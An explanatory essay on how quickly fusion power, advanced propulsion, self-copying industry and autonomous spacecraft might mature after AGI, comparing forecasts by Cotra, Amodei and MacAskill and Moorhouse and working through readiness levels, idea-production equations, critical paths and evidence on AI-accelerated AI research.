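# How Long Space Technologies Would Take to Mature After AGI

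## What is claimed, and when a technology counts as mature

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work of human researchers and engineers at least as well as they do. Many forecasters expect it to speed up science greatly. Spacecraft development is harder to speed up, because engineers have to build and fly the craft as well as design them. A craft that could reach another star within a human lifetime also depends on technologies not yet in service. The four most important are fusion power, propulsion far faster than today's rockets, industry that copies itself from local materials, and machines that withstand radiation and run without human help.

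Some forecasters think advanced space technologies would arrive very soon after AGI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent things far faster than people could. Within a year or two, she writes, they will likely develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" (machines that build with individual molecules). She is quoted in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by JS Denain and Anson Ho in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The essay gives their own views, not the group's.

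Denain and Ho split the argument behind such claims into two steps. The first is that AI gets much better very quickly once it does all of AI research, which they find plausible. The second is that, with enough of these systems at work, the exotic technologies arrive within a couple of years. This second step holds only if a shortage of extremely able workers is the main thing holding technology back, and they are much less sure of it. They argue that some technologies are harder to make than others, as a nuclear weapon is harder to make than an axe, so unless AI can do more or less anything, the wait must depend on how hard the particular technology is.

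### How the forecasts compare

Compression is the time a given amount of progress would have taken human researchers alone, divided by the time it takes with AGI. It makes different forecasts comparable. The forum essay *the future will be weirder than that* supposes that AI with a hundredfold speed-up could deliver self-replicating probes and nanotechnology in about five years instead of 500, a compression of 100. Cotra told Wiblin (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, that there is a pretty good chance of something like 10,000 years of progress by 2050. Over the 25 years to 2050, that is a compression of 400. The compression after AGI would be higher, because some of those years come before AGI.

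The best-known forecast is more moderate. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. This speedup of about 10 times matches the "century in a decade" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). Amodei extends his prediction to neuroscience but not to spacecraft. He names robotics, manufacturing and energy among the fields AI could help but doesn't discuss them further. He mentions space exploration only as an example of the "sci-fi" talk that he thinks stops people taking the subject seriously.

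Amodei's reasons do not carry over easily to starships either. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. Very few people make these discoveries, often repeatedly and often on small budgets. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody saw for another 25 years that it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams can work at once. This suggests that more and better minds would help biology enormously. A starship looks different in nearly all these respects. It is one large machine whose parts have to work together, and its builders need expensive hardware before they can learn much from testing it.

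Amodei also doubts very short schedules, even in biology, his own field. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. His objection must be to the short duration, since both schedules speed up progress at least 100-fold. He expects a fixed delay because experiments and hardware need a certain amount of time and number of attempts, however clever the people or machines in charge. Cotra's timeline of a year or two for near-light-speed flight is close to the one-year schedule he doubts most for biology.

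### When the clock starts

The forecasts also start from different moments. Cotra's year or two starts once huge numbers of superhuman agents are already at work. Amodei's 5 to 10 years start with what he calls powerful AI, which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. AGI as defined above is a lower bar than either, so an estimate that starts from AGI has to include whatever time the AI needs to improve itself and multiply.

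Both writers avoid the term AGI. In a January 2026 post, Cotra says she won't argue much with anyone who calls the term vague. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Wikipedia defines it as matching people across virtually all cognitive tasks. The difference matters for spacecraft because economically valuable work includes physical jobs such as welding and mining. AGI in the cognitive sense has no body, so at first it would have only the laboratories, factories and robots that already exist, plus any people willing to do physical work for it.

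Cotra prefers a stricter milestone that includes the physical side. Her "self-sufficient AI" is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, mines and robots behind them, that could keep copying itself if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. According to Cotra, though, Lee would not be surprised to see the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. They therefore disagree mostly about what happens after something like AGI exists, and about industry on Earth, where the mines and power lines are already in place.

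### Why a starship needs all this

A launch towards another star can mean very little without a stated speed. The Fermi Explorer Mission, a nonprofit, intends to send a small craft towards Alpha Centauri by the end of 2029. According to AInauten's *How AI plotted an interstellar journey to Alpha Centauri*, the 4.4 light-year trip could take up to 80,000 years, at an average of about 16 kilometres a second. Centauri Dreams reports that an AI system at the laboratory Physical Superintelligence found a new trajectory in a week. The craft first slows down so that its orbit swings closer to the Sun than Mercury, then fires its engine there, where its solar panels catch more light and each burst of thrust adds more energy. Even with this improved route, the flight will outlast any institution that could wait for the result.

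At a tenth of the speed of light, the journey to Alpha Centauri takes 44 years. Even without losses, accelerating a one-tonne craft to that speed takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, the full output of a one-gigawatt power station for 14 years. Fusion could supply this energy, on the ground or on board, but turning it into motion requires a new kind of propulsion. The equipment may be far too large to launch from Earth, which is the argument for self-replicating industry on the Moon or the asteroids. Autonomy matters because a craft at Alpha Centauri would wait almost nine years for a reply to a radio message, and because nobody can go out to replace a chip ruined by radiation.

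A design might do without one of the four. For instance, a sail pushed by lasers from home needs no fusion engine, though the lasers still need a power source.

### What "Eternity in six hours" shows

The best-known engineering sketch of a programme on this scale is Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens, by showing how easily an advanced civilisation could spread between galaxies. They used exploratory engineering, which means working out which machines known physics permits and future engineers could plausibly build.

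The plan begins on Mercury with one square kilometre of solar panels. The panels power mines, and launchers send the ore into space, where factories turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch, that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, that half the planet's material is usable, and that each batch takes five years to process and put in orbit. Under these assumptions, growth is exponential and Mercury is dismantled in 31 years and 85 days. Most of its mass leaves in the last four years, and the collectors form a swarm around the Sun.

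The swarm then powers a fixed launch system, such as a set of magnetic guns, which fires the probes. The probes use rockets only to brake on arrival. In the fusion version, the guns send about 1.5 billion probes of 15 tonnes each at 80 per cent of the speed of light, two to every galaxy within reach. Almost all of each probe is fuel, and the part that lands is a 30-gram replicator that copies itself from whatever material it finds. The launches use six hours of the swarm's energy output, which gives the paper its title.

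The calculation shows that one solar system has enough energy and material, and that no known law of physics stands in the way. It assumes that the technologies are already mature. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually reproduce anything that nature does, and that machines can perform any task a person can. They therefore consider it plausible that self-replicators and AI will be available "over the next few millennia". They also write that starting the project could take only decades, but those decades begin once the self-copying machinery works, so the figure does not forecast when that machinery will exist. They acknowledge that seeing that a machine is possible is the easy part, and that estimating when and how anyone could build it is much subtler.

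The launch time depends heavily on how mature the replicator technology is assumed to be. "Eternity in Six Hours" bases its 30-gram replicator on a comparison with bacteria, seeds and acorns, since an acorn weighs about a gram and builds a large structure using solar power. Its upper limit is a 500-tonne replicator from Robert Freitas's 1980 design for a self-reproducing probe, which needed 500 years to copy itself. Using the heavier replicator raises the time needed for the launches from six hours to 11,400 years. This hardly matters for a paper about aliens, because both times are tiny next to the age of a galaxy, but it matters a great deal for estimating a launch date.

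Armstrong and Sandberg themselves name two other weak points: the amount of dust between galaxies and the efficiency of the braking rockets. Their fission rocket, for example, gets 90 per cent of the theoretical energy out of its uranium, while reactor designs could then reach a little over 50 per cent.

### From effect to mature system

Engineers have a standard way to say how far along a technology is. NASA introduced technology readiness levels (TRLs) in the 1980s with seven steps and later extended them to nine, according to the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels*. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, a NASA white paper, presents them as a way to compare the maturity of quite different technologies. A rocket that puts satellites into orbit would climb the scale roughly like this:

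| Level | What engineers have | Example: a liquid-fuelled satellite launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principle | A vehicle that throws gas backwards gains speed forwards |
| 2 | A concept for using it | A calculation that liquid fuel could reach the speed for spaceflight |
| 3 | Proof of concept | A small test burn confirms the exhaust speed |
| 4 | Parts that work together in a laboratory | Pump, injector and combustion chamber run on a bench |
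| 5 | Parts that work in realistic conditions | The engine runs at full pressure and in a vacuum chamber |
| 6 | A prototype that works in realistic conditions | A complete test rocket flies at high altitude |
| 7 | A prototype that works in the real environment | A test rocket reaches space |
| 8 | A finished system that has passed its tests | The production launcher qualifies for flight |
| 9 | A system proven in operation | The launcher delivers working satellites |

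Konstantin Tsiolkovsky made the level 2 calculation in 1903. He worked out that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen would leave the engine fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder would not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later, as the Epoch AI essay notes, but nobody could launch a satellite yet.

News reports often don't distinguish between three points on this scale. A demonstrated effect, such as a reaction that releases energy or a material that survives a dose of radiation, is around level 3 or 4. *Appendix VIII*, from the US Government Accountability Office, puts laboratory demonstrations at about level 4. A working prototype is at level 6 or 7. A product reaches level 9 only after it has operated successfully where its users need it. At NASA, aeronautics research generally moves from components to whole systems at level 3 or 4, and people associate the levels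 above 6 with certification and commercial production.

Moving from a working prototype to widespread use can be slow even when the science is finished. Lee visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robots worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger but the robots were still not everywhere, even though he does not think the hardware needed any major breakthrough. He says that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases ten years ago, but that predicting when it would reach 99.99 per cent proved very hard. He expects humanoid robots to take 10 to 20 years to go from the first fully capable prototype to a hundred million or more cheap, repairable machines.

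Only part of that figure applies to a starship. Interstellar missions don't need a hundred million probes, so the years spent on mass production don't count, and Lee's examples come from companies that had only human engineers. Cotra replies that robots are held back more by their minds than by their bodies. If so, AGI would remove the larger obstacle. Reliability would still be a problem, because Lee's typical prototype runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days, while a probe has to last for decades without access to a workshop.

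Maturity has to mean a little more than technology readiness level 9, because a machine can reach that level on one short mission. A technology is mature when its makers have proven the complete system under the conditions in which it will be used, for a stated mission and lifetime, and are ready to build it again.

### From a claim to an estimate

Denain and Ho propose a three-step procedure. An analyst first picks a technology and defines it concretely. Their example is a probe that lands in a new star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and sends them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. The analyst then fixes assumptions about how many AI workers there are, how fast they run, and what physical equipment they control. One option is to assume an AI that can replace any remote worker and runs on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. Finally, the analyst estimates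 how long such an AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need. The analyst can then vary the assumptions to see how much the estimate changes.

The table below takes the first step for the four technologies.

| Technology | What counts as mature |
|---|---|
| Fusion power | A plant that delivers at least 100 megawatts of net electricity, averaged over a full year, and makes any fuel it cannot buy |
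| Advanced propulsion | A system that has brought a working probe to 10 per cent of the speed of light, with no need to brake at the target |
| Self-copying industry | A factory on the Moon or an asteroid that builds a working copy of itself with at least 95 per cent of the mass from local materials, after which the copy does the same |
| Radiation-tolerant autonomous machines | A spacecraft with a 50-year design life that has run unattended in deep space for at least a year and passed accelerated life tests |

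These are modest next to what Cotra describes, since a tenth of the speed of light is far below near-light speed. The factory may import up to 5 per cent of its mass, so its closure, the share it can supply for itself, is incomplete. A probe that had to copy itself at another star could import nothing. The allowance is mainly for chips; in a plan for lunar industry that Jack Clark summarises, only the sixth and last generation of machines makes all its electronics locally. No one can watch a machine run for the full 50 years and still report soon after AGI, so accelerated life tests have to replace most of that time. These tests use harsher conditions than real service so that years of wear appear in weeks or months.

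Denain and Ho say that almost nobody is doing this kind of analysis. Economists have asked what AGI would do to GDP, but a world economy a hundred times larger might or might not have starships. Other writers cite fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, as proof that physical things can multiply fast, but this is weak evidence about factories. Exploratory engineering comes closest, but it usually makes no explicit assumption about AI. The one public exception Denain and Ho can think of is Damon Binder's work on energy after AGI. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in weeks.

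Denain and Ho cite Tsiolkovsky and Arthur C. Clarke in reply to sceptics who say the future is too uncertain for such exercises to be worth anything. Clarke described communication satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they existed. Denain and Ho admit that they chose successes and that the record might look worse with failures included. Both men were right about what would work, but Tsiolkovsky could not have worked out from his equation that the wait would be 41 years. Denain and Ho call their task easier than ordinary forecasting because they mainly have to show a plausible path, but their third step also requires them to estimate a time. That estimate has to come from other evidence, such as how long comparable machines took to build and test.

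Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, just as a beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's moves. Denain and Ho suggest starting with a billion AIs that each match the best human experts at nearly everything, because this is easier to picture. If these AIs could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they failed, smarter systems might still succeed, so it would be useful to learn which step stopped them and whether greater intelligence would get past it.

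## How much research AGI could supply

In the second step of their procedure, Denain and Ho set the assumptions about the AI workers. The most important are how many copies run, how fast they think, how skilled they are, and which physical tools they control. The first three determine the research effort, which is the effective number of human and AI researchers working at one time. The fourth determines how much of that effort goes into laboratory work or test-stand experiments.

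### The AI workforce

Amodei forecasts millions of AI copies that run at 10 to 100 times human speed, can work separately or as a team, and can spend days or weeks on a task without supervision. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asks readers to picture 50 million geniuses who take ten cognitive actions for every one a person takes.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that there are roughly ten million working human researchers. If each AI copy were only as good as an average researcher, a million copies running at ten times human speed would match all of them. At the same speed and skill, Amodei's 50 million copies would equal 500 million researchers.

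This conversion counts one copy at ten times human speed as ten ordinary researchers, which probably undervalues speed. Ten researchers working in parallel may duplicate work, while one fast researcher can build on each result before starting the next. Skill is harder to convert. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, so a very able copy might count as hundreds of people. But skill adds little where data are missing. Amodei points to particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

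The AI Amodei describes can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, order materials, and give instructions to people. He compares adding intelligence to hiring more pilots for an air force, which helps little once there are no planes left for them to fly.

### How fast the workforce could grow

The case for a "century in a decade" depends mostly on growth after AGI, and much less on the number of AI copies at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with the trends of early 2025. The computing hardware available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. A million tokens (fragments of words) from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model could produce as many for about four cents. Together, these trends let companies run about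 25 times as many AI workers each year, while the number of human researchers was growing by about 4 per cent a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't assume that this pace will last. They describe two cases for the decade after parity, the point at which AI supplies as much research effort as all human researchers together.

| Yearly growth after parity | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
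| Computing used to train the largest models | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of the software | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Hardware for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over the decade | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative case, power shortages have already stopped the growth of training runs, and AI does not start a feedback loop of improvements to its own software. Such a loop continues only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. If the first generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the next, but that generation improved its successor only 1.5-fold, progress would soon slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that such a loop would accelerate, based on past efficiency gains in several kinds of software.

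A weakness of the conservative case is that it assumes power shortages stop training runs from growing, but that the hardware for running models still grows a thousandfold in ten years. More efficient chips could account for some of that growth, but much of it would need new factories and power stations. Even without new hardware, software gains would multiply research effort about 10,000 times.

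Parity with human researchers may also come some time after AGI. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 expert-level AI researchers, a hundredth of the human total. Matching the ten million human researchers would take almost three years if the number of AI researchers grew fivefold a year, and about a year and a half if it grew 25-fold. Estimates measured from AGI have to include this wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that there could be a fixed lag of a few years before the extra effort produces technological progress.

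### From effort to progress

Ten times the research effort doesn't produce ten times the progress, for two reasons. Researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way, mostly by duplicating work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Ideas also become harder to find as technology advances, because people tend to find the easy ones first. Economists call this "fishing out".

An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the level of technology already reached. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this one:

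**growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)**

- **A** is the level of technology. In practice it is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.
- **S** is research effort.
- **α** (alpha) is a constant that fits the equation to the pace of progress actually observed.
- **λ** (lambda) measures stepping on toes. At 1, twice the researchers would produce twice the progress. At the chosen value of 0.75, they produce 1.7 times as much, and a hundred times the researchers produce about 32 times as much.
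- **β** (beta) measures fishing out. At the chosen value of 2.4, doubling the level of technology cuts the growth that a given research effort can produce to about a fifth.

The equation accounts for the steady progress of the past century. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, S^λ grows by about 3 per cent, since 0.75 × 4 = 3. Progress holds steady only if A^β also grows by 3 per cent, so that the greater difficulty cancels the greater effort. A then grows by 3 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year. The "century" in "a century in a decade" means a hundred years of progress at this pace.

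Ten times that pace for ten years requires two increases in effort:

1. **A jump at the start.** Progress depends on S^0.75, so a tenfold rise in pace needs 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times the researchers.
2. **Faster growth afterwards.** Technology now advances by 12.5 per cent a year, so ideas get harder to find ten times as fast as before. Research effort has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4 per cent to keep up. Over ten years that is 1.4^10, or about 29-fold.

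Multiplying the two gives 21.5 × 28.9, or about 620 times the original effort. (The formula that MacAskill and Moorhouse print for the second factor would give growth of 12.5 per cent, which is the growth of technology, but their arithmetic correctly uses 40.)

The true requirement is somewhat higher. A hundred years of 4 per cent growth multiplies the number of researchers by about 50. Fitting that increase into ten years takes 48 per cent growth a year, which raises the total from 620 to about 1,100. A sudden jump in effort is also unrealistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if effort grew smoothly from the start, it would have to double every year, or grow about 1,000-fold in a decade. Solving their equation exactly gives 2.2-fold growth a year, or about 2,600-fold in a decade.

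Their conclusion still holds by a wide margin after this correction, because the conservative case supplies a 10 million-fold increase. They calculate that this increase would produce more than 300 years of progress in the decade. The exact solution is about 280 years, which is a compression factor of 28.

### Changing the assumptions

The same equation gives the effect of a different workforce. In the table below, AI workers of average skill join ten million human researchers, and the workforce then stays the same size for ten years.

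| AI workers added | Equivalent researchers | Pace at the start | Progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million at 10 times human speed | 10 million | 1.7 times normal | 14 years |
| 1 million at 100 times | 100 million | 6 times | 35 years |
| 50 million at 10 times | 500 million | 19 times | 64 years |
| 50 million at 100 times | 5 billion | 106 times | 118 years |

Making the copies more skilled has the same effect here as adding more of them. If each of the million copies in the first row did the work of ten average researchers, the result would be the same as in the second row.

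In the last row, research starts at over a hundred times the normal pace but yields little more than a century of progress, because the workforce doesn't grow and quickly uses up the easier ideas. The workforce's growth rate can therefore matter more than its initial size. If it starts at parity and grows 2.5-fold a year through better software alone, it produces about 127 years of progress in the decade. An analyst who assumes "a billion AI researchers" also needs to say whether that number grows.

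The values of λ and β come from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They estimated β at 3.1 for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, assuming that researchers never duplicate each other's work. If λ is set at 0.75, duplication explains some of the historical slowdown, and β falls to 2.4.

The data do not determine λ separately, so MacAskill and Moorhouse follow Bloom and colleagues in assuming 0.75. They cite evidence from other economists that it is above 0.5, and an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that about half of the apparent duplication comes from a decline in researchers' average ability, since the most able people go into research first. Copies of one AI model would not get worse as their number grew, so λ might be closer to 1 for AI.

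The 620-fold requirement rises to about 2,900-fold with a λ of 0.5 and falls to about 290-fold with a λ of 1. The choice of λ matters less in the conservative case, where effort grows so much that the decade brings about 220 years of progress with a λ of 0.5 and 315 with a λ of 1. The value of β makes no difference to either result. A higher β makes new ideas harder to find, but it also means that an ordinary century contained less progress, and the two effects cancel out.

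A bigger uncertainty is whether the equation still holds at such a scale. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the effective number of researchers grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020. The conservative case is a 10-million-fold increase, to the equivalent of 100 trillion people. Nobody has evidence about how much a research community that large would duplicate its own work, or whether it would find enough separate problems to work on.

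The equation also treats thought as the only input to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for laboratories and experiments by raising the required effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a wide margin in the conservative case. Versions of the equation that include physical inputs or sequential experiments give slower progress.

### An average over the whole economy

The "century" in this argument is a century of average progress across the economy, which could happen without a century of progress in rocketry. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that enough progress in mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and simulation-heavy fields such as computational biology could make up the total, even with no progress in medicine or high-energy particle physics. They expect the largest gains in fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, and smaller ones where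 experiments are slow or expensive.

This helps their argument, since slow fields can't lower the average by much. It is less helpful for planning a starship, which needs all its essential parts. If guidance software advanced by 300 years and the fusion engine by 20, the launch would have to wait for the engine.

The average is also hard to interpret. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that one can't simply add up progress in separate fields to get total productivity, because an industry that becomes very productive may shrink as a share of the economy. Their example is farming, which employed much of the US workforce in 1900 and now produces less than 1 per cent of the country's GDP. Very fast progress in software could likewise count for little in the total.

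A compression factor of 10 or 28 for the whole economy is therefore a poor guide to any single technology. It suits design work that people can do entirely on computers. For a fusion plant or a self-copying factory, an analyst has to find out how much of the usual development time is spent thinking and how much is spent building and testing.

### Research without apparatus

The simple equation should fit best where research needs no equipment beyond computers, as in predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods, at their current rate, would have taken 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one, a compression of 80 for that one task.

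The comparison makes AlphaFold look somewhat better than it is. AlphaFold mainly predicts the final shape of a protein, while experiments also give finer detail that matters for drugs. It also learned from structures that people had measured in laboratories, so its speed depended on decades of earlier experiments.

In mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof written in a sufficiently exact language. Many AI agents could therefore work on separate parts of a proof at once and learn almost immediately whether a step was valid. A thousand failed attempts by an agent would use only computing time.

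Much of spacecraft design, including flight software, orbit calculations and structural simulations, has some of these advantages. But unlike a proof that has passed its check, an engine design that passes a simulation still has to be built and tested. The simulation may also be wrong about the materials or plasmas that engineers understand least.

### AI research on AI

Evidence about AI research itself is more directly relevant to how fast the workforce could grow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks,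 computing, staff numbers and AI use.

Their main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3. When the evaluators included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. They say the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

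METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

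*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), based on METR's tests of public models, also reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) reached a different conclusion about the company's own work, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI is automating some parts of the work, but people remain involved.

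A month later the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His remark does not necessarily contradict the October finding, because AI can give that kind of help without speeding up the whole process by much. He may also be describing a later period, and the article gives no measurement to compare with METR's.

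The speed-up may differ between the two companies. The methods also differed, since METR compared rates of improvement on benchmarks while Google DeepMind judged the whole research process. On balance, the evidence suggests a modest speed-up at Anthropic, somewhere between 1.3 and 3 times, but it is too early to assume the same for every laboratory.

Even a twofold speed-up would matter a great deal if it compounded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though she did not work on the METR assessment and had not seen the redacted parts. If that extrapolation holds, the gap between AGI and the vast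 superhuman workforce in her forecast could be very short, and the different milestones from which forecasters start counting would fall at nearly the same time.

None of this evidence measures how quickly AI can develop hardware. AI researchers run their experiments on chips that are already installed, and they can change a program and try again the same day. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far it applies to messier work. The forecast that nothing will block further acceleration covers only AI research over about the next year. The Fermi Explorer Mission got its improved route in a week, but its launch is still about three years away.

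## How experiments limit the speed-up

More research effort shortens the thinking in a project, but engineers still have to build and test things. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical law. Most of its examples come from biology, but all five limits apply to spacecraft.

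### Amodei's five limits

Greater intelligence doesn't make physical processes such as cell division or hardware wear go faster. If an engine has to fire for five years, a full-length test under normal conditions takes five years. A Mars mission that misses its launch window has to wait about 26 months for the next one. Amodei adds that experiments often have to follow one another because each builds on the last, so a major project may have an "irreducible minimum" duration.

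A lack of data can also stop very able people. No spacecraft has flown at a tenth of the speed of light, so engineers know little about what interstellar dust would do to a hull at that speed. A grain weighing a millionth of a gram would strike with about 450 kilojoules, roughly the energy in 100 grams of TNT. That energy is easy to calculate, but the damage to a particular shield after thousands of such impacts is much harder to predict without testing one.

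Intrinsic complexity makes some things unpredictable even with good data. Amodei gives the example of three bodies moving under each other's gravity. Even a very powerful AI could predict their paths only slightly further ahead than people can today. In spacecraft electronics, nobody can predict which memory cell a cosmic ray will hit, so designers have to plan for an average rate of damage and check their estimate in a particle beam or in space.

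Human constraints include laws, habits and slow institutions. Amodei names nuclear power among the technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. A rocket carrying a reactor would face the same problem because it needs a government's permission to launch. An AI that respects the law would have to wait for the government's decision.

Physical law is the strictest of the five limits. At a tenth of the speed of light, a test craft takes ten years to cover one light-year, and its radio report takes another year to come back.

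Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first, but he expects it to find ways around most of them over time, for instance by inventing a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments. Only the limits set by physical law are absolute. Somebody still has to build and check a better test method before anyone can rely on it, so a schedule that starts at AGI has to begin with today's test stands, vacuum chambers and launch sites.

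### Thinking time and waiting time

Amodei's list can be turned into a formula, though he doesn't do so himself. The simplest one splits a project's duration into time spent thinking and time spent waiting for physical work to finish.

Suppose human engineers would need 20 years to develop an engine. Building and testing take 40 per cent of that time, or 8 years, and design, analysis and decisions take the other 12. If AGI does the thinking 100 times faster but building and testing take as long as before, the thinking takes about six weeks and the whole project takes about 8.1 years. If AGI thinks a million times faster, the project still takes about 8 years, so the overall speed-up is about 2.5 times in both cases.

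In general:

**project time = waiting time + thinking time ÷ speed-up of thinking**

The highest possible speed-up is 1 divided by the share of the original schedule spent waiting. Most of the gain comes from the first increases in thinking speed. If AGI thinks ten times faster than people, the 20-year project shrinks to 9.2 years, and all further increases in speed can save at most another 1.2 years.

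The formula can also be used to check other people's forecasts. Speeding up development 10-fold requires that builds and tests make up less than a tenth of the original schedule, and a 100-fold speed-up requires less than a hundredth. If human researchers would take 500 years to develop near-light-speed craft, building and testing could take at most two years in total under Cotra's forecast of a year or two.

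The 8-year figure in the example is too pessimistic because it leaves out any change AGI could make to the builds and tests. Teams often run tests one after another because they lack money, staff or a second test stand, and a project with more resources could run them side by side. But some builds and tests can't start until earlier ones finish. The total duration of the longest such chain is the serial floor, the shortest calendar time the project could take if all thinking were instant.

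### How to find the longest chain

Project planners call this chain the critical path. To find it, an analyst lists every build and test, but not the thinking, and records which other steps each one has to wait for. A step's earliest finish time is its own duration plus the latest finish time among the steps it waits for. The latest of these times is the serial floor.

Here is an invented plan for a new engine.

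| Step | Months | Waits for | Earliest finish (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Build a large test stand | 18 | Nothing | 18 |
| B. Test samples of material | 6 | Nothing | 6 |
| C. Build a small engine | 9 | B | 15 |
| D. Fire the small engine | 3 | C | 18 |
| E. Build a full-size engine | 12 | D | 30 |
| F. Fire the full-size engine | 6 | A and E | 36 |
| G. Build a test spacecraft | 15 | D | 33 |
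| H. Fly the engine in space | 12 | F and G | 48 |

The steps add up to 81 months, but the longest chain, B-C-D-E-F-H, takes 48. The test stand is not on that chain and could arrive a year late without delaying the flight. Even shortening a step on the chain may not shorten the project by the same amount. If a better factory built the full-size engine in 6 months instead of 12, the project would finish only 3 months sooner, because the flight would then have to wait for the spacecraft.

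Failures add to the minimum time. If the full-size engine breaks in its first firing and engineers have to build and fire another, the minimum rises from 48 months to 66. An estimate therefore has to assume how many attempts the technology will need, and assuming only one is very optimistic for a machine unlike anything before it.

The time needed also depends on how success is defined. Requiring a fusion plant to deliver power for a full year adds at least a year after its construction. Requiring a factory to build a copy of itself, and that copy to build another, adds two complete rounds of construction.

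### Jones's model of research tasks

Nobody has a step-by-step plan for a starship, so an analyst may need a cruder method. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, offers one that needs only three quantities. He treats research in any field as a large collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines.

- **γ** (gamma) is the share of tasks that machines perform.
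- **M** is how productive the machines are at those tasks.
- **θ** (theta) is the strength of bottlenecks. It is negative, and the further it is below zero, the more the worst-performed tasks hold back the result. At −1, the result is the harmonic mean of the output of all the tasks, an average that small values dominate. At very negative values, only the worst task counts.

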